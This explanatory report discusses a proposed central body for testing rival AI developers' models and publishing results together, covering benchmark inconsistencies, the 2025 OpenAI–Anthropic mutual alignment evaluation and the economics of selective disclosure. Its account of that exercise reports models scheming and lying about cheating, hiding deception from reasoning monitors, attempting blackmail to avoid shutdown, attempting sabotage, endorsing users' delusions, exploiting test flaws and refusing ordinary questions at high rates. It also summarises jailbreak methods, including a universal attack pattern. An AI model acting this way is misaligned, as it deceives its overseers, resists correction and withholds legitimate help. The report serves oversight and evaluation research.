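# A central body to coordinate AI model tests across developers and publish the results together

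## What would a central body for testing rival AI models do?

A coordinating body for AI model tests would run the same tests on competing companies' models and publish all the results together. No such body exists. It would work with the frontier developers, or labs, which are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the handful of other companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each company now tests mainly its own models, decides which outsiders may test them, and chooses which results to report.

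### Evaluations and the people who run them

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and a model's score is the share it solves. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test of safeguards, in which experts at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attacked those of GPT-5.5 and found a single pattern of attack that got the model to give forbidden hacking help for all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

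Current models carry out long tasks with software tools, so a tester has to build a harness around the model before the test can start. The harness is software that supplies the tools, keeps track of what the model has done and lets it retry after an error. Choosing a harness is part of elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools and effort a tester uses to bring out what a model can do.

Developers run most evaluations themselves, but they also admit third-party evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Since the launch of GPT-4, OpenAI has had outsiders run independent tests and review its own methods, and has had specialists probe a model on tasks from their fields. Third-party testing depends on the developer's consent, especially when testers need pre-release access to a model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes testers who in mid-2026 were getting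 days with a new model instead of weeks, often through a shared connection that capped their use. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators who rely on developers for access "have to stay on their good side". In December 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House that each would hire an external auditor by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

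Government institutes also test models, sometimes jointly. In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same three benchmarks on one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and their technical staff met weekly to compare notes. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* explains that the institutes wanted to learn how to test together, so they accepted that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a later exercise on models that act as agents, with participants from eight countries and the European Commission. A cross-lab test is harder to arrange than the 2024 pilot because it covers models from two or more competing developers instead of one company's model. UK AISI considers the science too young for an outside evaluation to certify that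 a system is safe.

Most readers find the results in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and their outcome. Other results appear in company blog posts, research papers and public leaderboards that rank models by score.

### Why the results rarely line up

Two system cards can both report a score on SWE-bench Verified even though the developers ran the test differently. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay by the person who wrote OpenAI's public critique of the benchmark, tracks how the settings changed between releases. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran 489 of the 500 tasks and gave the model three tools. For Claude 4, it ran all 500, removed one tool and turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 runs, and for Opus 4.7 it averaged five. OpenAI used a subset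 of 477 tasks, with four runs wherever it gave the details, until it retired the benchmark. Google averaged ten runs for Gemini 3, apparently on the full set.

The missing tasks alone can change a score. A model that solves 382 of OpenAI's 477 tasks scores 80%. If another tester counts all 500 tasks and the model fails the other 23, it scores 76%. Rival models' scores often differ by only about that much at launch.

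Effort can matter much more. According to OpenAI's playbook, when UK AISI raised a model's budget in one hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Scoring also requires judgement. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Its reviewers then excluded successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test, and the estimate fell to about six hours. Two competent evaluators who disagreed about whether to count those successes would publish estimates that differed by a factor of about two.

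Results are also hard to compare because each developer reports them when it launches a model, and the test or the software that runs it may have changed by the time a competitor launches. When METR added tasks and moved to new testing software, it retested models with the new setup. A reader comparing system cards from three companies cannot rerun the tests. The companies also don't always test the same version of a product. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* found that they rarely evaluate a model both before and after adding safeguards, which can greatly change how a model answers a dangerous question.

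*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so a reader usually has nothing to check a figure against. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. That share needs some caution because the threshold ignores chance variation, and a broader count in the same paper, covering all pairings with more than one reporter, puts the share of differing scores at 7.2%. The finding on documentation is less ambiguous. For 180 pairings that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers had recorded none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders had recorded about a sixth of them.

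### Five tasks that one body need not combine

A common test would remove much of this variation, but "running a common test" covers several jobs.

| Task | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Choosing tests | Fixing the list of evaluations, the settings and the scoring rules before anyone sees a result |
| Obtaining access | Getting each developer's permission and a working connection to the right version of its model |
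| Running tests | Carrying out the evaluations and checking for errors, refusals and cheating |
| Holding results | Keeping finished results confidential until the release |
| Releasing results | Publishing them, with enough detail for readers to interpret them |

Existing organisations and proposals cover parts of this list. UK AISI has presented international guidance on choosing benchmarks and keeping settings comparable, which other evaluators can follow. The research groups Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis run public benchmarks on models already on sale, so they need no special access. Reuel and colleagues collect and display other people's results. METR comes closest to covering the whole list. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that it gets early access to models at OpenAI and Anthropic and publishes its findings. But it works through its relationship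 with each company, and outsiders without such a relationship often cannot get full access.

A central body could also specialise in passing on information, without running tests itself. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive standard reports of flaws in AI systems and route them to everyone affected. Similarly, a body coordinating tests could have developers test their own models under an agreed procedure and submit their results, then publish all the results together on one day. This would cost far less than running its own laboratory, but the body would have to trust every developer to follow the procedure.

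A neutral tester offers little protection if the developer picks the tests or can hold back the report, because either power lets it influence how its model appears. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues more generally that even a rigorous evaluation is of little use if it is reported selectively. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that, when evaluators work inside a developer, the company should have no right to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

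Synchronised publication is easy to confuse with complete publication. Publication is synchronised when all participants' results come out at the same agreed time, and complete when every result from an agreed list comes out, whoever it favours. If two developers take the same ten tests and each publishes only its best four results on 1 March, publication is synchronised but incomplete. If one publishes all ten results on 1 March and the other publishes all ten in June, publication is complete but not synchronised, and only the first developer's failures are public until June.

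### Coordinated pausing, 2023

The idea of one outside party testing several labs' models is at least three years old. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out what developers might do if one of them discovered that its model had a dangerous ability, such as finding security holes in software or helping to design a biological weapon. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
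2. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses training and release of that model and of similar ones, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers receive notice of the discovery and pause their own related work.
4. During the pause, the developer and any outside auditor investigate the capability, and the developer puts precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work only when the model meets agreed safety thresholds.

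Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which range from voluntary pauses under public pressure to pauses required by law. In the version most relevant to a coordinating body, each developer signs an agreement with the same "mutual auditor". The auditor tests all their frontier models using one process and one set of thresholds, and is allowed to warn the other developers when a model fails. Alaga and Schuett thought this version particularly promising. They expected developers to hesitate to give one auditor so much power, and to agree only if they trusted the auditor, found the tests objective and saw their main competitors join.

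In this plan for developers to stop work together, the mutual auditor would choose the tests with the developers' input, obtain access and run the evaluations. It would notify other developers only if a model failed, and neither result would lead to a public comparison of the companies. The voluntary version expects developers to publish short summaries of their results before they deploy a model, but each would do so for its own model and on its own schedule, with no provision for joint publication.

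### Proposals for joint testing and joint release

Nobody appears to have published a full plan combining a neutral tester, a fixed list of tests and a common release date. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, the 2026 essay that traces the changing SWE-bench settings, comes closest. It proposes that third parties use a standard method to run every evaluation in a model release or system card. A company would submit its model at least a week before launch and tell the auditor which evaluations it wanted. The auditor would commit in advance to publishing the results at launch. If the company preferred its own harness, the auditor could run the test with that harness as well as by the standard method and report both results. The auditors would ideally be non-profits with several funders, and AI companies would hold no seats on their boards.

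This combines independent testing with guaranteed publication of the results. Publication would still be incomplete, because the company picks the tests and can leave out any it expects to do badly on. Results for different models would also not appear together, since each set would come out with its own model.

The essay also suggests a stopgap that is closer to joint publication. Until suitable auditors exist, the companies would agree on shared methods for public benchmarks and publish results for current and retired models in "a joint report co-signed by participating labs". The essay does not settle who would choose the benchmarks or whether a company could withdraw a poor score, and both would affect how complete the report is.

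Other proposals focus on testing and give less detail on how the results would be published. After OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba urged labs to keep testing their rivals' models, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists jointly developing and running standard evaluations as one way labs could cooperate, but its entry on this contains no rule on publication. Tech Policy Press imagines a network of independent institutes with stable funding that would test systems before and after release and publish their methods and results. It does not call for the institutes to publish on the same day.

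The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing a joint body. According to press reports summarized in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards for testing models before release and for certifying auditors, but testing standards would not by themselves require developers to publish their results together.

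A coordinating body that performed all five tasks would therefore have to combine several designs. Alaga and Schuett propose a single auditor under agreement with every developer, and the 2026 essay proposes standard settings and an advance commitment to publish. A list of tests that no participant can shorten and a shared release date would extend those proposals.

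## What did OpenAI and Anthropic learn from testing each other's models in 2025?

OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses in the other's models, along with strengths that some of its own models lacked, but the results did not establish a ranking. The companies ran the tests in June and early July 2025 and published their reports together on 27 August. No central body took part. The companies agreed on access and a release date, and each chose and ran its own tests and wrote its own report.

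### How the exchange worked

Both companies tested models that were already on the market. OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT that summer. Each company also ran its tests on its own models, so both reports compare the two families. Newer models have since surpassed all six, so the scores are now useful mainly for showing how such an exchange works.

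o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer directly. The Claude models can do either, and OpenAI mostly tested them with reasoning on.

OpenAI tested the Claude models through a public API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. According to OpenAI (2025), each company also relaxed some safeguards outside the model because they would have interfered with the tests. The scores therefore describe models with weaker safeguards than ordinary users would have encountered.

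The tests covered alignment, or whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. Each company used its own internal tests, and OpenAI made only minimal changes to its set. The companies released their reports at the same time, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI advised people to read both.

### What OpenAI found

OpenAI first tested whether models respect the instruction hierarchy, which ranks built-in rules above a developer's instructions and a developer's instructions above a user's. In one test, OpenAI hid a password in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores. On a harder version, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini. They also beat o3 on a test in which a user presses the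 model over several turns to break a system instruction.

Some of the responses scored as failures in the conflict test were sensible. In one scenario, the system prompt told the model to speak only in poems, and the user then described a friend who seemed to be having a severe allergic reaction. Every model gave plain medical advice instead of a poem. The scoring rule counted this as a failure, although OpenAI considered it the right response.

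The Claude models scored slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into giving help it should refuse. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or adding distracting instructions. OpenAI's staff read many of the failures and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. For example, when a user asked how to hide discrimination against tenants, Opus 4 explained fair housing law and recommended equal criteria for everyone, but the grader marked this as a failure. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Opus 4. The Claude models did have one real weakness, which was that they were more likely than o3 to answer a harmful question rephrased as a question about the past.

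In another jailbreaking test, the model played a mathematics tutor who must not give away the answer. Sonnet 4 without reasoning beat Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin. OpenAI's models accept an extra layer of instructions from developers, and o3 scored above 0.98 with it. OpenAI compared the models' scores without this layer because the Claude models had no equivalent.

The hallucination tests measured how often models state falsehoods as fact. The Claude models made few false statements but refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. On questions about real people, o3 and o4-mini refused about a tenth as often as the Claude models. o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more wrong ones. GPT-4o did best on these questions. On a set of short factual questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and both Claude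 models, so they differed mainly in how often they answered. Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the questions about music and 33% of those about history.

Whether the Claude models did well on these tests depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. OpenAI preferred a refusal to an error but thought so many refusals made the models less useful. It had turned off web browsing for these tests, and the questions were almost trivial for current models with browsing on.

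OpenAI also tested for scheming, in which a model pursues a goal by deceptive means. With Apollo Research, it had built 13 scenarios that gave a model a reason to cheat and a chance to lie about it. In one, a model has to tidy up the code for an evaluation, and its research funding will end if the true success rate comes out. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times per model and averaged the rates. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning schemed notably more. Overall, the two companies' models schemed at almost the same rate.

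The models differed more in their written reasoning. When o3 planned to lie, it usually stated the plan openly. Opus 4 often avoided mentioning deception while it deceived, so a person monitoring its reasoning would have had more trouble catching the deception.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic relied more on long simulated conversations. Its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describes a set of hand-built scenarios and thousands of exchanges between the tested models and Claude-based agents. An investigator agent also ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model, each about 100 turns long. Most of the main findings are comparisons in words rather than percentages.

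The models differed most on misuse. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users make drugs, develop biological weapons or plan terrorist attacks. They often needed little persuasion beyond a direct request, at least when the system prompt was permissive. Opus 4 resisted more but sometimes helped, and Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

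Anthropic's flagship, Opus 4, did poorly on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Some models came to endorse simulated users' delusions, including paranoid ones. Anthropic saw this most often in Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, usually after the model pushed back at first.

To test for self-preservation, Anthropic gave models a strong reason to avoid being shut down and an obvious chance to blackmail someone. All of them attempted blackmail at least some of the time. A separate Anthropic study from June 2025 shows how hard it is to compare such rates. In a chart that Willison reproduces, Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. The rates for o3 and o4-mini were only 9% and 1%, but according to *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*, these came from a scenario adapted for them, so the tests were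 somewhat different.

Raw scores were also misleading in the tests of sabotage, where a model tries to do a hidden harmful task alongside its assigned one. The Claude models succeeded most often, but Anthropic attributed this mainly to their being better at long tasks in general. Once it allowed for that, o4-mini looked relatively effective. o3 was overcautious more often than Sonnet 4, refusing inappropriately in about 4% of the extreme scenarios compared with less than 1%.

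Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than Opus 4 on most measures, but found the other OpenAI models more worrying overall than the Claude models, especially on misuse. It was "not acutely concerned" about large-scale sabotage or loss of control with any model it tested. It was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3.

### Why the scores do not make a ranking

OpenAI warned that it was not attempting "apples-to-apples" comparisons, since each company knew its own models better and had different access to them. Comparison was difficult in the conflict test, for example, because human testers had looked for conversations that made particular OpenAI models fail, and OpenAI then replayed the same prompts to the other models.

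If testers find 100 conversations that model A fails, and model B fails only 20 of them, model B looks much safer, but nobody has searched for the conversations that model B would fail. For this reason, OpenAI considered the Claude models' lead on this test unsurprising. It had also developed nearly all the scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. Both tests were probably harder for OpenAI's models than for Anthropic's.

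Anthropic's tests had different flaws, some of which also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. Most of the tests used a text format that did not follow OpenAI's advice for its API, which may have held back its reasoning models. Some relied on prefilling, in which the tester writes the start of the model's answer, but OpenAI's API did not offer this to outsiders. Claude models also did much of the summarising and scoring, so a bias towards answers in Claude's style could have affected the results. OpenAI's o3 did better than Opus 4 despite these disadvantages, so that finding is harder to dismiss than a result in Anthropic's favour would have been.

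### What the companies coordinated, and what a neutral body would change

OpenAI and Anthropic published their reports at the same time, but outsiders cannot tell whether the reports were complete, because the companies published no agreed list of tests to check them against. Each company did publish results that favoured the other. OpenAI reported that the Claude models had beaten o3 on the conflict test, and Anthropic reported that o3 was better aligned than its own flagship. But either company could have left out an embarrassing test without readers noticing, and would have a stronger incentive to do so in an exchange with more at stake.

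Each company also wrote its own account of what the results meant. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, between the tests and the publication of the results. In the first paragraph of its report, OpenAI says GPT-5 improved substantially on sycophancy, hallucination and resistance to misuse, and it later answers Anthropic's criticisms by pointing to GPT-5 again. These claims may well have been true, but GPT-5 was not among the models tested, so readers were comparing Anthropic's findings about older models with OpenAI's own description of the new one.

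A neutral body could have fixed the list of tests in advance and reported every result. It could have had testers search equally hard for weaknesses in each model instead of replaying attacks on one company's products. It could also have used a grader that neither company had built, and written one summary. If OpenAI had wanted to mention GPT-5, the body could have tested it or said that it had not tested it. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but thought that shared software and more standardisation would make the next round easier, and it named the American and British government institutes as outside evaluators who could help with this.

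A neutral tester would still have faced other problems. In some of OpenAI's scenarios, the models detected that they were being tested and may have behaved better as a result. A neutral tester using the same scenarios would have the same problem. Automatic graders would still make mistakes, and the companies' products would still offer different features, such as OpenAI's extra layer of instructions. A neutral tester would also know each model less well than its developer does. This would treat the companies more equally, but the tester could miss faults that a developer would know how to find.

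If the companies had first had to agree on a common list of tests, they might have left out some useful ones. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, Anthropic argues that there are too many ways to design test scenarios for one research team to explore alone. Some of Anthropic's tests covered subjects outside OpenAI's usual priorities, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", and OpenAI valued them because they showed how its models behaved in less familiar situations. A central body could reduce the risk of losing such tests by running a common set and letting each participant add its own, provided that it published those results as well.

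### The dispute over access

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API on 29 July, before the reports appeared. Wired reported the decision on 1 August, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes the article. An Anthropic spokesperson said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's commercial terms bar customers from using its service to build a competing product.

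Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, reports that OpenAI replied that it had used the access for benchmarking and safety improvements. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's own models on coding, writing and safety. OpenAI called this "industry standard". Anthropic said it would still provide access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, so the dispute did not rule out another exchange.

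The exercise exposed a weakness in testing between rivals. A company can use the same access to check a competitor's model for dangerous behaviour and to learn how to beat it, and the competitor has to judge which is happening. Developers would have less reason to suspect a neutral body that sells no models, although they would still need to trust it with their information.

### Attempts to repeat the exchange

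OpenAI's Zaremba called for more tests between rivals in an interview with TechCrunch on the day the reports came out. According to OODA Loop, he argued that such collaboration mattered more now that AI was entering a "consequential" stage of development. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, also wanted to repeat the exercise.

The companies have not published a second exchange, but The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that they came close to agreeing on one in 2026. According to a Chinese financial news brief, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the agreement would have been legally binding and would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones. Each company would also have promised not to keep the other's data.

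The deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it "for unknown reasons", according to coverage quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests two obstacles. One is distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. Testers collect such answers, which may be why the draft barred the companies from keeping data. The other is liability, since a company that releases a model after a rival's written warning can be shown to have known the risk. Both explanations are plausible, but neither company has confirmed them.

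The idea has gained prominent supporters anyway. In July 2026 Elon Musk proposed that leading AI companies review one another's models before release, with government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). This would go further than the 2025 exchange or the abandoned deal, which covered only models already on the market. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan.

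In the meantime the companies have kept testing rivals' models without a formal exchange. OpenAI and Apollo Research found covert misbehaviour in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to test other models, and in January 2026 it added 70 new scenarios and results for newer models, according to its *Alignment Science Blog*. In July 2026 Anthropic (2026) published simulations covering at least 14 models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek. These simulations were far broader than the 2025 exchange, but one competitor again chose the scenarios, and this time it also chose when to publish.

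## Why do developers publish selectively, and what would simultaneous release change?

Developers publish selectively because a company that reveals its poor results looks worse than rivals that hide theirs. A binding promise to publish every result would remove that incentive, provided the companies made it before they knew their results, but a shared release date alone would not.

### Two labs and four tests

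Suppose labs A and B run the same four tests on their models. A's model does better on the first two, B's does better on the last two, and each lab announces only the results where its model won. Both announcements are accurate, but a customer who reads only one will think that lab has the better model. A reader who finds both will have all four results, but will not know whether the labs ran other tests. If both models had also done badly on a fifth test, neither lab would have had much reason to mention it.

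The table below gives each lab an invented payoff for each combination of choices. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B publishes everything | B publishes only its wins |
|---|---|---|
| **A publishes everything** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A publishes only its wins** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both labs publish everything, readers trust the results and both labs benefit. If both publish only their wins, readers discount the results and each lab gets a payoff of 1. If only A publishes everything, its report shows that it lost to B twice, while B reports none of its own losses.

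Whatever lab B does, lab A does better by publishing selectively. If B publishes everything, A gets 4 by publishing selectively and 3 by publishing everything. If B publishes selectively, A gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by publishing everything. B faces the same choice, so both labs publish selectively and get 1, although each would get 3 if both published everything. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

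Repeating the exchange with each new generation of models could discourage cheating. A lab that cheats gains one point now, but loses two points in every later round if its rival responds by publishing selectively from then on. Honesty is then the better strategy if the lab values each round at least a third as much as the one before it. But the rival can only retaliate if it can tell that the first lab left something out, and without an agreed list of tests it often can't.

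The labs could instead sign a contract that requires both to publish everything and takes effect only if both sign. If B signs, A gets 3 by signing and 1 by refusing. If B refuses, there is no contract and A gets 1 either way, so signing never leaves A worse off. A coordinating body could enforce the contract by holding the results and releasing them itself. Cheating gains a lab one point whatever the other lab does, so a penalty of more than one point would also work, but someone would have to detect the cheating.

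Labs need to sign the agreement to publish before they see any results. At that point, two evenly matched labs can each expect to do better on about half the tests. A lab that already knows it did worse on three out of four has a reason to refuse. A right to withdraw later causes the same problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that an exit clause encourages developers to take part but lets them block unfavourable findings, so the public learns only that a review took place.

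The payoffs also assume that the labs are about equally good. A developer that expects to lose nearly every test may prefer to stay out of the agreement, and a promise among the others gives it no reason to join.

### What a shared date does fix

Publishing on the same day leaves the payoffs in the table unchanged, so each lab still does better by publishing selectively. But it does stop one lab from adjusting its report to the other's, as long as neither sees the other's draft. If lab A published in March and lab B in June, B could see which of A's results attracted attention, then drop an awkward comparison, choose a more flattering setting or test a newer model. In 2025, OpenAI's report already contained answers to Anthropic's criticisms, so OpenAI had apparently seen them in advance. A central body could prevent this by collecting each lab's comments before showing it anyone else's results.

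A shared date also spares any lab from being the first to admit a failure. Suppose lab A reveals in March that its model helped testers plan a chemical attack, and lab B's model did the same but B doesn't publish until June. A is alone in the headlines for three months. With a joint release, reporters see both results at once, as they do when bank supervisors publish many banks' stress tests together. But if B leaves its failure out of the release, A is still alone in the headlines.

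The two rules therefore support each other. Complete publication removes the advantage of hiding a loss, and a shared release date makes labs more willing to commit to complete publication because none of them will be the only one for months to have admitted a loss.

### When readers treat silence as bad news

In theory, labs might publish everything even without a contract. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the underlying argument in 1981, and the process is called unraveling. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* describes a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misstate them. If disclosure is free and the buyer can detect that the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes it is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

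Suppose readers know that four labs took a safety test and that their scores, in some order, were 20, 40, 60 and 80. If all four stay silent, readers assume that each scored the average, 50. The lab with 80 looks better if it publishes, so it does. The remaining three average 40, so the lab with 60 publishes too. The last two average 30, so the lab with 40 publishes. Only the lab with 20 is still silent, and readers can work out its score.

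The unraveling argument depends on several conditions, and AI testing meets few of them. One is that readers know the lab has a result. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), unraveling fails when readers are unsure how much evidence someone holds and that person cannot prove a lack of it. If a system card omits a test, the model may have failed it, or nobody may have run it. A lab that withholds a bad result therefore looks the same to readers as a lab that never ran the test.

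For every lab to publish, publishing must also have no drawbacks. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that when disclosure has drawbacks, anyone whose news falls below some threshold keeps quiet. If the drawbacks were equivalent to losing 15 points for each lab in the example, the lab with 40 would no longer publish, because publishing would raise its apparent score by only 10. Readers could not then tell the lab with 40 from the lab with 20. For AI developers, the drawbacks include the work of preparing a detailed report and the risk of exposing trade secrets or a weakness that attackers could use.

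Readers also have to be suspicious enough of missing results. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in an experiment where one player held private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the others were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback. People who read system cards rarely get such feedback, because withheld results seldom come out later.

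Finally, everyone has to agree on which results are good. A high score on a test of hacking skill may attract a security company and alarm a regulator. If the score is missing, a regulator who assumes the worst will suspect that it was high, while a customer will suspect that it was low. A developer may have left it out because it was high or because it was low.

### Would a list of the tests be enough?

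A central body could publish the list of tests each lab took and let the labs decide which results to release. Labs would find this easier to accept than complete publication, and it would meet the first condition, because readers would know which results were missing.

Drug companies have also reported their trials selectively. In *Trials, tricks and transparency*, Dahm, González and Porteiro model a compulsory register of clinical trials combined with a voluntary database of results. In their model, this combination can produce full transparency, because a company gains nothing by hiding a trial's outcome once doctors know that the trial took place.

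In the model, full transparency also discourages companies from running trials at all, because it reduces what they gain from them. An AI developer that had to list every safety test could similarly avoid an embarrassing entry by not running the test. A central body would reduce this problem by choosing the tests itself, although a developer could still refuse to take part.

A list alone would probably not be enough for AI. Most of its readers would be customers and journalists, and the experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that many of them would miss a blank entry or misinterpret it. Some blanks would also have innocent explanations, such as a biological test whose details are too dangerous to publish. In those cases, the body could publish the score and withhold the details. The list would be a useful fallback if developers refused to commit to publishing results, and complete publication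 requires a list anyway, as the 2025 exchange showed.

The list would also have to cover every version of a model that a lab submitted. Otherwise a lab could enter 20 versions, publish the best score and truthfully report that it had taken the test.

### Signs of selective reporting

Outsiders cannot see the results that companies withhold, so researchers must rely on indirect evidence. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one announcement. A few, such as the science test GPQA Diamond, were widely used.

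Selective publication would produce this pattern, but there are other possible causes. Developers build models for different purposes, and new benchmarks keep replacing those that have become too easy. Baack and colleagues also left out system cards, which contain many results that never reach an announcement. Still, by their figures, a customer who compares two announcements will often find few tests in common. *GardenBench* (2026) says that under the usual practice, developers can publish results from benchmarks on which a model does well and withhold weaker ones.

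The evidence is more direct for Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told an interviewer that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks. So even if each score was genuine, no single model had achieved all of them.

Other evidence suggests the problem is limited. For leading models released between 2023 and 2025, Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with scores from its own tests. Most matched closely, and systematic exaggeration was rare. But most developers do report GPQA, so the comparison provides little evidence about the tests they leave out.

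*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested for selection more directly. It estimated models' abilities from nine benchmarks that leading labs had reported and from ten they had not. If labs trained for the tests they advertise or reported only flattering scores, models should look better on the first set. The difference was not statistically significant. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a modest effect, but the result is evidence that selection does not greatly distort the overall picture of what models can do.

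Developers publish safety results less consistently than capability results. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that seven of nine developers publish numerical safety measures and that six compare successive versions of their models. In one model card, xAI corrected an error in its earlier reporting. The paper found no public way to tie those results to the exact model that customers are using. Makers of AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, disclose much less. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that, of 30 agents reviewed, 25 came with no internal safety results and 23 with no data from outside testing.

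Developers who publish safety results may still leave out information that readers need to judge them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports on chemical and biological tests against a reporting standard called STREAM. For its best-documented test, Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro fully or partly met 5 of 19 criteria. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23.

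Outside testing has not filled these gaps. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that developers had internally run 68% of the 519 evaluations it traced in 75 system cards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and that by some analyses the quality of this reporting has declined.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*, April 2025

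The most detailed case of selective publication comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns millions of these votes into a rating for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons and found that some developers had tested many versions of a model in private and made only the best one public. It identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic labs.

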